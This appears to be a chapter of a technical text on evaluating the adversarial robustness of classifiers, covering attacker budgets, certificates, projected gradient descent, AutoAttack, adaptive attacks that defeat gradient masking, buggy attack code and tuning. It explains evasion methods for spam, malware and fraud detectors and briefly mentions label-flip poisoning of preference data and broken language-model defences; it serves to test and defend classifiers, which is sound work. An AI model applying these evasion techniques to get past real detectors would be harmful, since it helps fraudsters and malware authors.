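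A budget per input suits limits that apply to each input separately, such as the need to keep every email readable. A shared budget suits an attacker with one pool of resources, such as a fraudster with $1,000 who can buy 50 cards at $20 each and use them wherever they help most. Shared budgets are also common when the attacker tampers with training data. In their intrusion-detection example, Biggio and colleagues let the attacker inject malicious traffic that makes up as much as half of the training set. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) considers data sets of $N$ pairs of answers, each labelled with the answer people preferred. The attacker chooses up to $K$ labels to reverse, and the defender knows only an upper bound on the number reversed. For attacks on networks, Vorobeychik describes a limit on the number of links the attacker adds or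 removes anywhere in the graph.

Both kinds of limit can apply at once. A spammer with a fixed amount of time also can't change an email so much that nobody understands it. The evaluator can model this with a total budget shared across all inputs and a cap on each input, and should report both numbers.

### Changes that no budget should allow

A change that alters an input's true label, or stops a malicious file from working, is not a successful attack, and this limits how large the budget can be. A spammer can often keep a message readable by misspelling words instead of deleting them, because people still read "che4p" as "cheap". However, Biggio and colleagues changed the lists of words that represent the emails, not the emails themselves. Their experiment doesn't show whether a message with 50 inserted or misspelt words would still sell anything, so the results at the largest budgets may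 overstate the danger.

Changes to malware are more strictly limited because the program still has to run. Vorobeychik notes that an attacker may be unable to change features essential to the malware's malicious function, and that norms don't capture this constraint. An evaluator can forbid changes to those features, or build the altered program and run it to check that it still works.

In tabular data, some changes produce records that can't exist. Ben-Tov and colleagues give the example of a phishing page whose altered record has 100% empty links and 20% links to other sites. On loan data, Zeng and colleagues first ran an attack without constraints to prevent such records, then discarded the invalid ones. On average, only 3.7 valid records that changed the model's prediction were left. When they built the constraints into the attack and let it change only fields that a borrower can influence,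 it found 2,832.3 at the same perturbation budget. The first result makes the model look very robust, but only because the attack was producing impossible records. The evaluator should therefore apply the constraints during the attack, not afterwards.

Kireev and colleagues argue that any change the attacker can make and afford is a threat if it achieves his goal, even if it alters the true label. This makes sense for card fraud, because a stolen card is still stolen whatever device the thief pretends to use. It is less convincing for loans, because an applicant who really increases his income may become able to repay. Approving him would then be correct, but an evaluator who keeps the old label would count it as an error.

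For images, people can check whether the original label still fits after an attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, ran this check on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The standard $\ell_\infty$ budget is 8/255, which lets each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, change by at most 8. Their best network classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images correctly under attack. Three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 altered images that had fooled it. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, which suggests that the attack had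 produced a recognisable picture of something else.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate average human accuracy at about 90%, assuming that people would correctly label every image the network got right. A network that matched human accuracy would then also fall well short of 100% at this budget. But the estimate is based on three people from the research team, and the attack targeted the network rather than them.

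When Bartoldson and colleagues leave out the 727 images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49%. This correction is probably too generous. The attack produced one altered version of each image, and a different version within the same budget might have fooled the network while still looking like the original object. The raters also checked only the images the network got wrong. Some of the altered images it got right may have been invalid too, and leaving those out would lower its accuracy.

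An evaluator can find the upper limit for a new data set the same way, by asking people to label altered inputs at increasing budgets. These people should also label the originals, because people make mistakes on those too. Once they mislabel many more altered inputs than originals, some of the original labels are wrong for the altered inputs, so falling accuracy no longer reflects only the classifier's mistakes.

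## Making the simulated attack strong enough

Once the evaluator has decided what the attacker may change, she has to find changes that fool the classifier, and a weak search can miss them. Carlini and colleagues illustrate this with a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker who searches deliberately may find it quickly.

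### Upper and lower bounds

An attack therefore gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a mathematical proof that no change within the budget makes the classifier err on a given input. Let $A_{\text{cert}}(b)$ be the share of test inputs with such a proof at budget $b$, and $A_{\text{att}}(b)$ the share that survive a particular attack. Then

$$A_{\text{cert}}(b) \;\le\; A(b) \;\le\; A_{\text{att}}(b).$$

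The five-word spam filter from the background section is simple enough that we can compute all three. Its weights are +3 for "prize", +2 for "free", +1 for "click", −2 for "meeting" and −1 for "agenda". The five spam emails score −1.5, 0.5, 2.5, 4.5 and 5.5, and the filter catches those that score zero or more.

Suppose the spammer uses a weak attack, only inserting "meeting" and "agenda" instead of also deleting words. With two changes he gets the third email through, but not the fourth ("prize, free"), although deleting its two words would have worked.

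No single change lowers the score by more than 3, the largest weight, so the filter is guaranteed to catch any spam that scores at least $3b$. This simple certificate is quick to check but pessimistic, since only one word has a weight of 3.

The exact answer comes from the sorting attack in the background section, which always finds the best changes against a linear filter. Let $r_i(x)$ be the amount by which changing word $i$ lowers the score. It equals $w_i$ if the word is present and has a positive weight, $|w_i|$ if it is absent and has a negative weight, and 0 otherwise, because the spammer leaves the other words alone. With these amounts sorted from largest to smallest as $r_{(1)}, r_{(2)}, \dots$, the lowest score he can reach is

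$$\min_{x' \in S_b(x)} g(x') = g(x) - \sum_{k=1}^{b} r_{(k)}(x).$$

If the result is below zero, the sorted changes are a successful attack. If it is zero or more, the same calculation is a certificate. For "prize, free, click" and two changes it gives 5.5 − 3 − 2 = 0.5, which proves that the filter catches every version of that email. Over all ten test emails, including the five legitimate ones that nobody alters, the results are:

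| Budget | Simple certificate | Exact robust accuracy | Accuracy under the weak attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

At a budget of three, the filter catches none of the five spam emails, but testing with the weak attack makes it look as if it still catches two.

Neural networks have no such shortcut, but their designers can sometimes compute a certificate, which is a proof that no attack within the budget can succeed. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) describes methods that calculate a range for each of the network's outputs, guaranteed to hold for every input within the budget. The proof succeeds if the bottom of the true class's range is above the top of every other class's range. The ranges are often too wide to show this. For example,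 if $x$ lies between −1 and 1, then $x - x$ is always 0, but a method that tracks only ranges gives −2 to 2. Such errors can grow from layer to layer.

Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs when they are available. In 2019, however, they found that proof methods often worked only on networks designed for them, and that the best defences without proofs had far higher estimated robustness. A proof also covers only the inputs it was computed for, so it guarantees nothing about emails that arrive later. Most evaluations of neural networks therefore rely on the upper bound on robustness that a simulated attack provides, and a weak attack can make that bound too high.

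### Projected gradient descent

The usual attack on images and other numerical inputs is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs access to the classifier's weights, from which it computes a gradient showing how the loss changes as each pixel changes. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe the procedure, which for an $\ell_\infty$ budget runs as follows:

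1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step size $\alpha$, up or down, whichever raises the loss.
4. Move any pixel that is now further than $b$ from its original value back to that limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

In symbols, each round computes

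$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_{S_b(x)}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x_t}\ell(f(x_t), y)\big).$$

Suppose two pixels both start at 0.50, with a budget of 0.10 and a step size of 0.04. If raising the first pixel and lowering the second increases the loss, the attack moves to (0.54, 0.46) and then to (0.58, 0.42). The third step would reach (0.62, 0.38), which exceeds the budget, so the projection returns it to (0.60, 0.40). In a linear classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere, so (0.60, 0.40) is the worst case within the budget. In a neural network, the best direction can change as the pixels change, so PGD recomputes the gradient at every step.

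The fast gradient sign method takes only one full-sized step in the initial direction. Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on it because its inventors never meant it as a strong attack.

PGD can also get stuck, because it climbs towards higher loss from its starting point and may stop at a local peak where the classifier is still right. Evaluators therefore restart it from other random points and count the image as an error if any run succeeds. If each run had an independent 30% chance of success on some image, ten runs would have a 97% chance of finding an error. Real runs are less independent because they follow gradients of the same network. Restarts also can't help if those gradients are misleading everywhere.

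### Combining different attacks

AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, is a fixed set of four attacks with preset settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size; one maximises the cross-entropy loss, and the other targets particular wrong classes in turn. The third, a minimum-norm attack, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth works without gradients, changing random square patches of the image and keeping the changes that help the attack. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

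The evaluator should combine attacks image by image, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends. Suppose a classifier labels 100 images correctly and two attacks each fool it on 40 of them. Reporting only the better attack gives a robust accuracy of 60%. But if the two sets of 40 don't overlap, the classifier withstands both attacks on only 20 images, so the correct figure is 20%. Adding an attack helps only if it searches differently from the others. Carlini and colleagues note that one popular method is almost the same as PGD apart from the random start, so running both adds little.

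### Attacking each classifier separately

An evaluator who saves time by altering the test data against one classifier and reusing it on others will overestimate how robust the others are. Suppose filter A gives "prize" a weight of 3 and "free" a weight of 1, filter B has these weights the other way round, and both have a constant of −2. An email with both words scores 2 on each filter. The best single change against A is to delete "prize", which lowers the score to −1 on A but only to 1 on B. B appears to withstand the attack, but deleting "free" instead would have lowered its score to −1 and got the email past it.

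Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) found in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* that the success of such borrowed attacks depends mainly on the vulnerability of the target classifier and the complexity of the surrogate, the classifier on which the attacker prepared the changes. A borrowed attack may fail because of the surrogate, so its failure is weak evidence that the target is robust.

The attack's settings may also need tuning for each classifier. Andam and colleagues studied reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error to control simulated robots. They trained agents with six defences and attacked each with 432 settings of one attack. The strongest 5% of settings against one defence had little in common with the strongest 5% against another. These attackers are neural networks that also need training, so their settings may matter more than PGD's. But someone who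 tunes an attack on an undefended classifier and reuses the settings on other classifiers still risks attacking them too weakly.

### Adaptive attacks

Some defences leave a network's errors in place but make gradients useless for finding them, which is called gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues examined one in which each layer keeps only its $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero. A tiny change in the image can affect which values are kept, so the output jumps and the gradient stops pointing towards an error. PGD then fails even if the network misclassifies many images within the budget.

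An adaptive attack is designed against a specific defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* specifies that the attacker builds it after the designer has finished the defence, uses full knowledge of how the defence works, and obeys only the threat model's limits. If the designer then repairs the defence, the evaluator needs a new adaptive attack.

Attackers can often recover a useful gradient. If the defence first cleans the image with an operation that has no gradient, the attacker runs the operation as usual but computes the gradient as if the operation had left the image unchanged. This approximation is reasonable because a cleaned image looks much like the original. If the defence makes random choices, the attacker averages the gradient over many of them. Carlini and colleagues suggest first fixing the random choices and checking that the attack succeeds. If it fails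 even then, the attack is probably faulty.

The attacker also needs a loss that measures progress towards causing an error. Tramèr and colleagues found that some defences had originally been evaluated with a loss that an attacker could fully maximise without fooling the classifier. The margin loss in Torkamani's experiments has a milder form of this weakness, since it can reward the attacker for pushing an already misclassified item further in the wrong direction.

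Researchers have found it hard to attack their own defences properly. By 2019, others had broken most published defences, often soon after publication. Carlini and colleagues responded by recommending that evaluators state a threat model, attack the complete defence adaptively, check that the search has converged, try attacks without gradients, and release their code. They warned that a useless defence could still satisfy every item on this list.

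A year later, nearly all new defences came with adaptive attacks, compared with about a third in 2018. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen of these defences from leading conferences. Using only known techniques, they substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, in most cases to that of an undefended classifier. A common mistake had been to reuse an attack adapted to an earlier defence. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so we can't infer from this result what share of all defences would fail. But it does show that the presence of an adaptive attack in a paper is poor evidence that the attack was a good one. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that adaptive attackers had also broken many published defences for language models.

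Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defences. A fixed set of attacks such as AutoAttack is therefore a useful minimum test, but passing it is not enough for a defence that changes how the network computes its output.

### How much a short search can miss

Even when PGD works, it may need many more steps than the evaluator gives it. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the extra steps matter. The "budget" in their title is search effort, and they kept the perturbation budget fixed at an $\ell_2$ norm of 0.25, with pixel values between 0 and 1. They took 42 pretrained vision encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers, and trained a linear classifier on top of each to sort photographs into 100 classes.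 They then ran PGD on the same 994 images for every encoder, first with 10 steps and then with 200, using two step sizes and five starts per step size for each step count.

The encoder ViT-B/16 survived the 10-step attack on 60.1% of the images it had classified correctly, but the 200-step attack on only 8.4%. The survival rate of DINO ViT-S/16 fell by just 2.0 percentage points between the two attacks, while 17 of the 42 encoders lost at least 20 points. The survival rate after 10 steps did not predict the size of the drop. The rank correlation between them was −0.006, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

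A short search can therefore rank classifiers in the wrong order. In a check with a standard attack, ConvNeXt-Small had a survival rate of 55.5% after 10 steps, compared with 39.8% for ResNet-18. After 100 steps, ConvNeXt-Small's rate had fallen to 28.0%, while ResNet-18's was still 38.1%.

Huang and colleagues found a better predictor in data that the short attack already produces. For each image, let $M$ be the margin, meaning the score of the true class minus that of its closest rival. Let $L$ be the largest drop in the margin that the gradient at the original image predicts for any change within the budget. Let $D_1$ be the actual drop after one full-sized step in that direction, and $D_k$ the largest drop found by PGD with $k$ steps, or by the single step if that did better. The drift is

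$$\rho_k = \frac{D_k - D_1}{L}.$$

It measures how much further damage the repeated steps did beyond the single one. The margin that remains after the attack, also divided by $L$, is

$$\frac{M - D_k}{L} = \frac{M}{L} + \frac{L - D_1}{L} - 1 - \rho_k,$$

and the image survives if this is positive. On the right-hand side, only the drift depends on the number of steps.

Suppose two images each have a margin of 3, and ten steps of PGD lower it by 2.4. Both survive with a margin of 0.6, so they count equally toward the survival rate. For the first image, $L = 2.4$ and the single step lowered the margin by the full 2.4, so the drift is 0. For the second, $L = 2$ and the single step lowered the margin by only 1.2, so the drift is 0.6. Changing direction let the ten steps lower the second image's margin twice as much as the single step did, which suggests that further steps could lower it more.

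Encoders with a larger median drift after 10 steps tended to have a larger loss in survival between 10 and 200 steps (rank correlation +0.811 across the 42 encoders). The correlation was +0.882 on eleven encoders held out from the main study, and +0.819 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget, where the longer attack had 100 steps instead of 200. Many of the 42 encoders are closely related, so Huang and colleagues also resampled whole families of encoders, which gave a 95% interval of +0.423 to +0.945 for the main result.

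Evaluators can use drift to decide which classifiers to attack for longer. If an evaluator could attack only eleven of the encoders for 200 steps and chose those with the highest drift, all eleven would be among the seventeen that lost at least 20 points. Choosing eleven by survival rate would include five of those seventeen, about as many as choosing at random.

According to the paper's introduction, attacking the whole pool took 2.15 GPU-hours with 10 steps and 41.03 with 200. An appendix instead gives the same numbers as the lowest and highest compute time for a single encoder. The introduction's version is more plausible, because 20 times as many steps should take about 20 times as long, and 41.03 is about 19 times 2.15.

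Drift is less useful for showing that a search has finished. In a separate run by Huang and colleagues, ViT-B/16's survival fell from 8.2% at 200 steps to 5.9% at 500, so even 200 steps were not enough. There is also little evidence about classifiers trained to resist attacks. The study includes four robust encoders, and none of them lost any accuracy between 10 and 200 steps at this perturbation budget. Low drift is also not a reliable sign of robustness when a defence may be masking gradients, because the single step and the repeated steps could both fail for the same reason, leaving little difference between them.

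### Unreliable attack code

An attack's software implementation can also weaken it. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on image classifiers, allowing each implementation 2,000 passes through the network per image. A PGD step takes one forward pass and one backward pass, so this is enough for about 1,000 steps.

For every image, they recorded the smallest successful change that each implementation found, and treated the smallest of these as the best known result. They then scored each implementation by how close its robustness curve came to the curve for the best known results. A score of 100% means that the implementation matched the best known result on every image, although an untried attack might do better.

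The same attack could score very differently in different libraries. On CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_1$ budget, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in its inventors' code and 26% in a library called ART. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to ART's default of starting the attack five times instead of once, which used up the attack's passes at large perturbation budgets before it could try smaller ones. The extra starts should make the attack stronger at one fixed perturbation budget with no limit on passes, so the default isn't exactly a bug.

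The inventors' code isn't always the best choice either. On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, it scored 36.2% with an $\ell_2$ budget and 39.1% with an $\ell_\infty$ budget, while the version in a library called AdvLib scored 95.9% and 97%. The two versions use different losses by default. Cinà and colleagues also found coding errors that made some attacks crash. An unsuitable default is harder to notice than a crash, because it only makes the model look more accurate under attack than it should. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) therefore advise users to check an implementation carefully before they evaluate a model with it.

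### Deciding when to stop searching

An evaluator can't prove that a finite search has found every error, but can check whether more effort is likely to change the result. The procedure below is based mainly on advice from Carlini and colleagues.

1. Run the attack on a classifier that is known to be weak, such as the same network without its defence. If the attack fails there, repair it before doing anything else.
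2. On a sample of inputs, plot accuracy against the number of steps until the curve is flat. Do this at the largest perturbation budget in the planned sweep as well as at the tuning budget, because larger budgets generally need more steps.
3. Double the number of steps, then separately double the number of restarts, and count the inputs that newly become errors. Decide beforehand how many are acceptable. If two classifiers differ by 3 percentage points on 1,000 inputs, 20 new errors on one of them are too many.
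4. Try attacks that search differently, including one without gradients, one borrowed from a similar classifier, and a random search with several hundred thousand samples on about a hundred inputs. They should almost never succeed where the gradient attack failed.
5. If they often do, suspect gradient masking, design an adaptive attack and return to step 2. For a new kind of defence, design one anyway.
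6. Combine all the attacks input by input, and report the steps, step sizes, restarts and losses along with the result.

The fourth step matters because a flat curve can mean either that the attack found nearly all the errors or that misleading gradients stopped it early. Doubling the steps changes nothing in either case. The evaluator also has to repeat the checks for each classifier, since ten steps were almost enough for DINO ViT-S/16 but far too few for ViT-B/16.

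The number of steps an attack needs varies. For images with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, Carlini and colleagues found that gradient attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, depending on the data set, but they mention cases in which attackers needed a million.

Limited search effort is part of the threat model when a server caps the attacker's queries. Attacks that don't use gradients can need more than 100,000 queries, so a cap of 1,000 would stop many of them. But the cap protects the classifier only if the attacker can't obtain its weights or open many accounts. The attacker may also train a similar classifier, search on it without limit, and send the server only the finished attack. An evaluator who assumes a cap should include attacks developed on a similar classifier, and report the capped result next to one from an unlimited search, so that readers can see how much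 of the robustness depends on the cap.

Computing time rarely limits an attacker who has the weights. If attacking all 42 encoders took 41.03 GPU-hours, the 200-step attack took less than four seconds per image, including all restarts, so an attacker with anything to gain would be unlikely to stop after 10 steps to save time.

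## Choosing the budget used for tuning

An evaluator has to choose the tuning budget, usually without knowing how much a real attacker will change an input. She can set the search effort by raising it until the result stops changing, but she has no similar method for the tuning budget. Her choice of budget determines which classifier she then tests at every other budget.

### The tuning procedure

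```
choose the tuning budget t, the attack and the candidate settings
for each combination of regularisation strength and training budget:
    train a classifier, saving a copy every 10 epochs
    for each saved copy:
        attack every validation input against this copy, with budget t
        record the share of inputs still classified correctly
keep the copy with the highest share and change nothing more
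attack the test data against this copy at every test budget
```

An epoch is one pass through the training data, so choosing among the saved copies means choosing when to stop training. Regularisation is a penalty on large weights or any similar restraint on the classifier. Like Torkamani, the evaluator chooses all the settings together and runs a new attack on the validation data for every copy.

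Suppose she tries five regularisation strengths and four training budgets, one of them zero. That makes 20 training runs. If she saves ten copies of the classifier during each 100-epoch run, she has 200 copies in all. Testing them on 1,000 validation images takes up to 200,000 attacks. If each attack takes 100 steps from each of five starting points, the total is up to 100 million gradient steps. The final sweep needs half as many steps if she tests one classifier on 10,000 images at ten budgets above zero.

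Adversarial training takes more computation than either. With 50,000 training images and ten steps per image in each epoch, one run takes 50 million steps, and the 15 runs with a training budget above zero take 750 million. Weakening the attack on the validation data would therefore reduce the total only slightly.

The evaluator can also safely save some of that effort by running a short attack first. Accuracy under a short attack is an upper bound on accuracy under a longer attack that includes it. If one copy classifies 47% of the validation images correctly under the full attack, she can discard every copy that scores below 47% under the short one. To tune at a second budget, she can reuse all 200 copies and repeat only the validation attacks.

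### Why the best training budget can differ from the tuning budget

Suppose a spam filter uses only the number of suspicious words in an email, and each change the spammer makes removes one. In the training data, the legitimate emails have 0, 1 and 2 suspicious words, and the spam emails have 8, 9 and 10. The learning algorithm sets the threshold halfway between the highest count among the legitimate emails and the lowest count among the spam emails after the attack.

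With a training budget of 2, the mildest spam still has 6 suspicious words, so the threshold is 4. The validation data contain a spam email with only 5. At a tuning budget of 2, the spammer cuts this to 3 and gets the email through. A training budget of 5 would have set the threshold at 2.5, so the filter would have caught the email. The larger training budget helps because the training data contained no spam as mild as this.

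A larger training budget can also do harm. The lower threshold blocks a legitimate email with three suspicious words, which the higher one would have let through. With a training budget of 8, the attacked spam has 0, 1 and 2 suspicious words, the same as the legitimate mail, so the algorithm can't separate the two. Whether the benefit or the harm is greater depends on the data, so the evaluator has to try several training budgets.

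The two budgets can also differ because the attack used in training is stronger or weaker than the one used in tuning, as in Globerson and Roweis's experiments with deleted pixels.

### What experiments have found

In different experiments, the best training budget has been below, equal to or above the tested one.

In *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, Wang and Zhang (2018) tried to speed up adversarial training by altering each training image with a single large gradient step towards the wrong class with the highest predicted probability. They also moved part of each label's weight to other classes. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 (out of 255) and tested them all at 8. The networks trained at 4 did best. Under a 200-step attack, they classified 57.6% of images correctly on average, compared with 51.7% for those trained at 8. Their clean accuracy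 was also higher, at 93.0% against 90.8%.

The comparison used gradient attacks, so gradient masking may have distorted it. Wang and Zhang observed masking when they trained with budgets of 12 or 16. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein later ran AutoAttack on one of the networks from this work and found a robust accuracy of only about 29% at the same test budget. A training budget of 4 may still be better than 8 for this method, but the published difference is weak evidence for that.

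The opposite result came in the same year from Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. Interval bound propagation is a certificate method based on guaranteed output ranges, like those in the previous section. The training loss combines the ordinary loss with the loss on the worst outputs that these ranges allow, so the network learns to be both accurate and easy to certify. Gowal and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 0.1 to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They compared interval bounds with standard adversarial training and with an earlier certificate method by Eric Wong and colleagues. The table gives the training budget with the lowest error for each method and test budget:

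| Test budget | Interval bounds | Adversarial training | Wong's certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Training above the test budget helped two of the methods but not the third, even on the same images. According to the main text, the training and test budgets were equal for CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers), but an appendix lists training budgets 10% above the target.

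Kinfu and Vidal (2022), in *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*, trained networks to recognise 101 human actions, such as sports, in short videos. They tested each network with $\ell_\infty$ budgets from 0 to 15. In the last three rows, the budget varied during training:

| Training budget | Accuracy at 0 (%) | At 4 | At 8 | At 12 | At 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
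| None | 92.3 | 2.65 | 2.38 | 2.11 | 1.89 |
| 4 | 70.1 | 40.5 | 19.9 | 12.8 | 10.4 |
| 8 | 64.1 | 39.9 | 23.3 | 13.6 | 10.6 |
| 12 | 34.3 | 24.8 | 17.8 | 13.5 | 12.1 |
| Adaptive, 0 to 12 | 54.5 | 38.3 | 25.7 | 18.7 | 16.0 |
| Rising from 0 to 12 | 61.1 | 42.2 | 29.2 | 21.0 | 17.2 |
| Falling from 12 to 0 | 47.8 | 24.4 | 11.5 | 6.61 | 5.40 |

Kinfu and Vidal conclude in their abstract that a smaller training budget gives more robust networks, but they write in the body of the paper that a network trained at the tested budget "almost always outperforms" the others. Among the networks trained with fixed budgets, the second statement fits the results better, but the evidence for it comes mostly from the test budget of 8, where the matching network leads by 3.4 percentage points. The matching network leads by only 0.6 points at a budget of 4, or about 23 of the 3,783 test videos, and is 0.1 points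 behind at 12.

Training above the test budget helped where it reduced clean accuracy only slightly, so differences in lost clean accuracy may explain much of the disagreement. An input that the classifier gets wrong before any attack counts as an error at every test budget, so lost clean accuracy lowers the whole robustness curve. On MNIST, the clean error of the reported interval-bound networks rose only from 1.06% to 1.66% between training budgets of 0.2 and 0.4. With Wong's certificates, it rose from 1.08% at 0.1 to 13.52% at 0.3. In the video experiment, clean accuracy fell from 70.1% at a training budget of 4 to 34.3% at 12.

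The choice of budget also depends on the images. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and an attacker with a budget of 0.4 can only raise a black pixel to 0.4 and lower a white one to 0.6. The network can still tell the two apart, so even a large training budget leaves the digits recognisable. Ordinary photographs and videos don't have such a clear gap between dark and light pixels.

The attack used in training is another likely cause. Wang and Zhang took only one step per image, which works less reliably at large budgets. Kinfu and Vidal tried three step sizes at a training budget of 8, and accuracy at a test budget of 8 ranged from 13.9% to 23.3%. That range is wider than the gap between training budgets of 4 and 8 in the table, where the step size always equals the training budget. The ranking might change with a better step size for each budget. None of these studies isolates one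 cause, because they differ in data, networks and training attacks.

An evaluator should try training budgets on both sides of the tuning budget $t$, such as $0$, $t/2$, $t$, $1.5t$ and $2t$. If the largest value performs best, she should try larger ones. She should also tune the training attack's step size.

### Choosing when to stop training

In 2020, Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter showed that training for too long can make an adversarially trained network less robust. After a certain point, robust accuracy kept rising on the training images but fell on the test images, which they called robust overfitting. Many designers keep the final version of a deep network because performance on ordinary test data often improves for as long as training continues. In adversarial training, stopping earlier, at a point the researchers could choose using held-out validation images, made the standard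 method about as robust as newer, more complicated ones.

Clean validation accuracy can keep improving while robust accuracy falls, so the evaluator needs to attack the saved copies to choose a stopping time, as in the procedure above. The best stopping time can also differ between training budgets. In the video experiment with a rising budget, the gap between training and validation accuracy widened as training went on. If the evaluator compared only final copies, a training budget might score poorly only because its run went on too long.

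Longer training isn't always harmful. Wang and Zhang found that all their networks did better with 200 epochs than with 100, although the doubts about their attacks apply here too.

### Tuning on clean accuracy and margins

Robust accuracy is not much use for tuning if it is zero for nearly every candidate at the tuning budget. An evaluator can then use a smaller budget or a score that still distinguishes between candidates.

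Miller, Chan and Eliassi-Rad (2023), in *Complex Network Effects on the Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks*, took the second approach. Their classifiers label items in a network, such as scientific papers connected by citations, using the items' features and links. The attacker picks a target and changes links before the designer trains the classifier. A direct attack changes the target's own links, and one or two changes are often enough. An influence attack changes only the links of the target's neighbours.

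Miller and colleagues tuned each classifier using a weighted sum of its F1 score before any attack and the average margin of ten randomly chosen targets after five direct changes. They averaged the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, over the classes so that small classes counted as much as large ones. They searched a coarse grid, then moved each setting by 10% to see whether the weighted sum improved. They tuned every combination of classifier, attack and method of choosing the training data in the same way.

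They then measured how many changes an attacker needs to reach a given success rate, allowing up to 20 in direct attacks and 50 in influence attacks. The largest gain was on CiteSeer, a network of 3,312 papers. Choosing the labelled papers so that the other papers had labelled neighbours more than doubled the number of changes an influence attack needed at several success rates.

However, an average margin can favour the less accurate classifier. A classifier with a margin of 0.1 on all ten targets averages 0.1 and gets every target right. One with a margin of 0.9 on five targets and −0.3 on the other five averages 0.3 but gets half of them wrong. With only ten targets, chance can also affect the choice. The tuning used only direct attacks, so other settings may work better against influence attacks.

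### When the attacker's budget is unknown

Let $A_s(b)$ be the robust accuracy on the validation data of a classifier with settings $s$ at budget $b$. The evaluator can use several rules to choose $s$ based on this accuracy. The last column of the table shows the result of applying each rule to the three video networks with fixed training budgets. The accuracies used there are test results, so they only illustrate the rules.

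| Rule | Choose the settings with | Training budget chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely budget, here 8 | the highest $A_s(8)$ | 8 |
| Largest plausible budget, here 15 | the highest $A_s(15)$ | 12 |
| Weighted mixture, here with equal weights | the highest $\sum_b \pi(b)A_s(b)$ | 4 |
| Worst-case regret | the lowest $\max_b\,[\max_{s'}A_{s'}(b) - A_s(b)]$ | 4 |

Tuning at the most likely budget is simple, and it works well if the evaluator has some evidence for her guess. But it doesn't measure accuracy at other budgets, so if two candidates have almost the same accuracy at a budget of 8, she may choose the one that fails badly at 12.

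Tuning at the largest plausible budget is the same as maximising the worst accuracy over all plausible budgets, because robust accuracy never rises with the budget. A classifier with 60% robust accuracy at the largest budget therefore has at least 60% at every smaller one. But tuning this way can greatly reduce accuracy when the attack is weaker or absent. In the video experiment, training at a budget of 12 instead of 8 raises accuracy by 1.5 percentage points at a test budget of 15 and lowers it by 29.8 points when there is no attack. Torkamani and Lowd lost almost no accuracy by tuning against a strong attacker, so the loss has to be measured for each data set.

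A weighted mixture uses more information, because it weights each budget $b$ by the evaluator's probability $\pi(b)$ that it is the real one. Small changes in these probabilities can change which network is chosen. With equal weights, the networks trained at budgets of 4 and 8 average 30.7% and 30.3%, so slightly more weight on a budget of 8 would reverse the choice.

A candidate's regret at a given budget is how far its accuracy falls below that of the best candidate at that budget. The largest regret of the network trained at 4 is 3.4 points, at a budget of 8, and that of the network trained at 8 is 6.0 points, at a budget of 0 (no attack). The evaluator can use regret without assigning probabilities to the budgets, and budgets at which every candidate does badly get little weight. But she must still choose which budgets to include. If she is sure that someone will attack and leaves out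 0, the largest regret of the network trained at 8 falls to 1.5 points, and it becomes the better choice.

Regret also depends on the list of candidates. Suppose the evaluator adds the network with the rising budget, which is the best of the four at every budget above zero. The largest regret is then 9.3 points for the network trained at 4, 7.4 for the one trained at 8, and 9.0 for the new one. Adding the new network switches the choice from the network trained at 4 to the one trained at 8, even though the new network itself isn't chosen. An evaluator who uses regret should therefore fix the list of candidates in advance.

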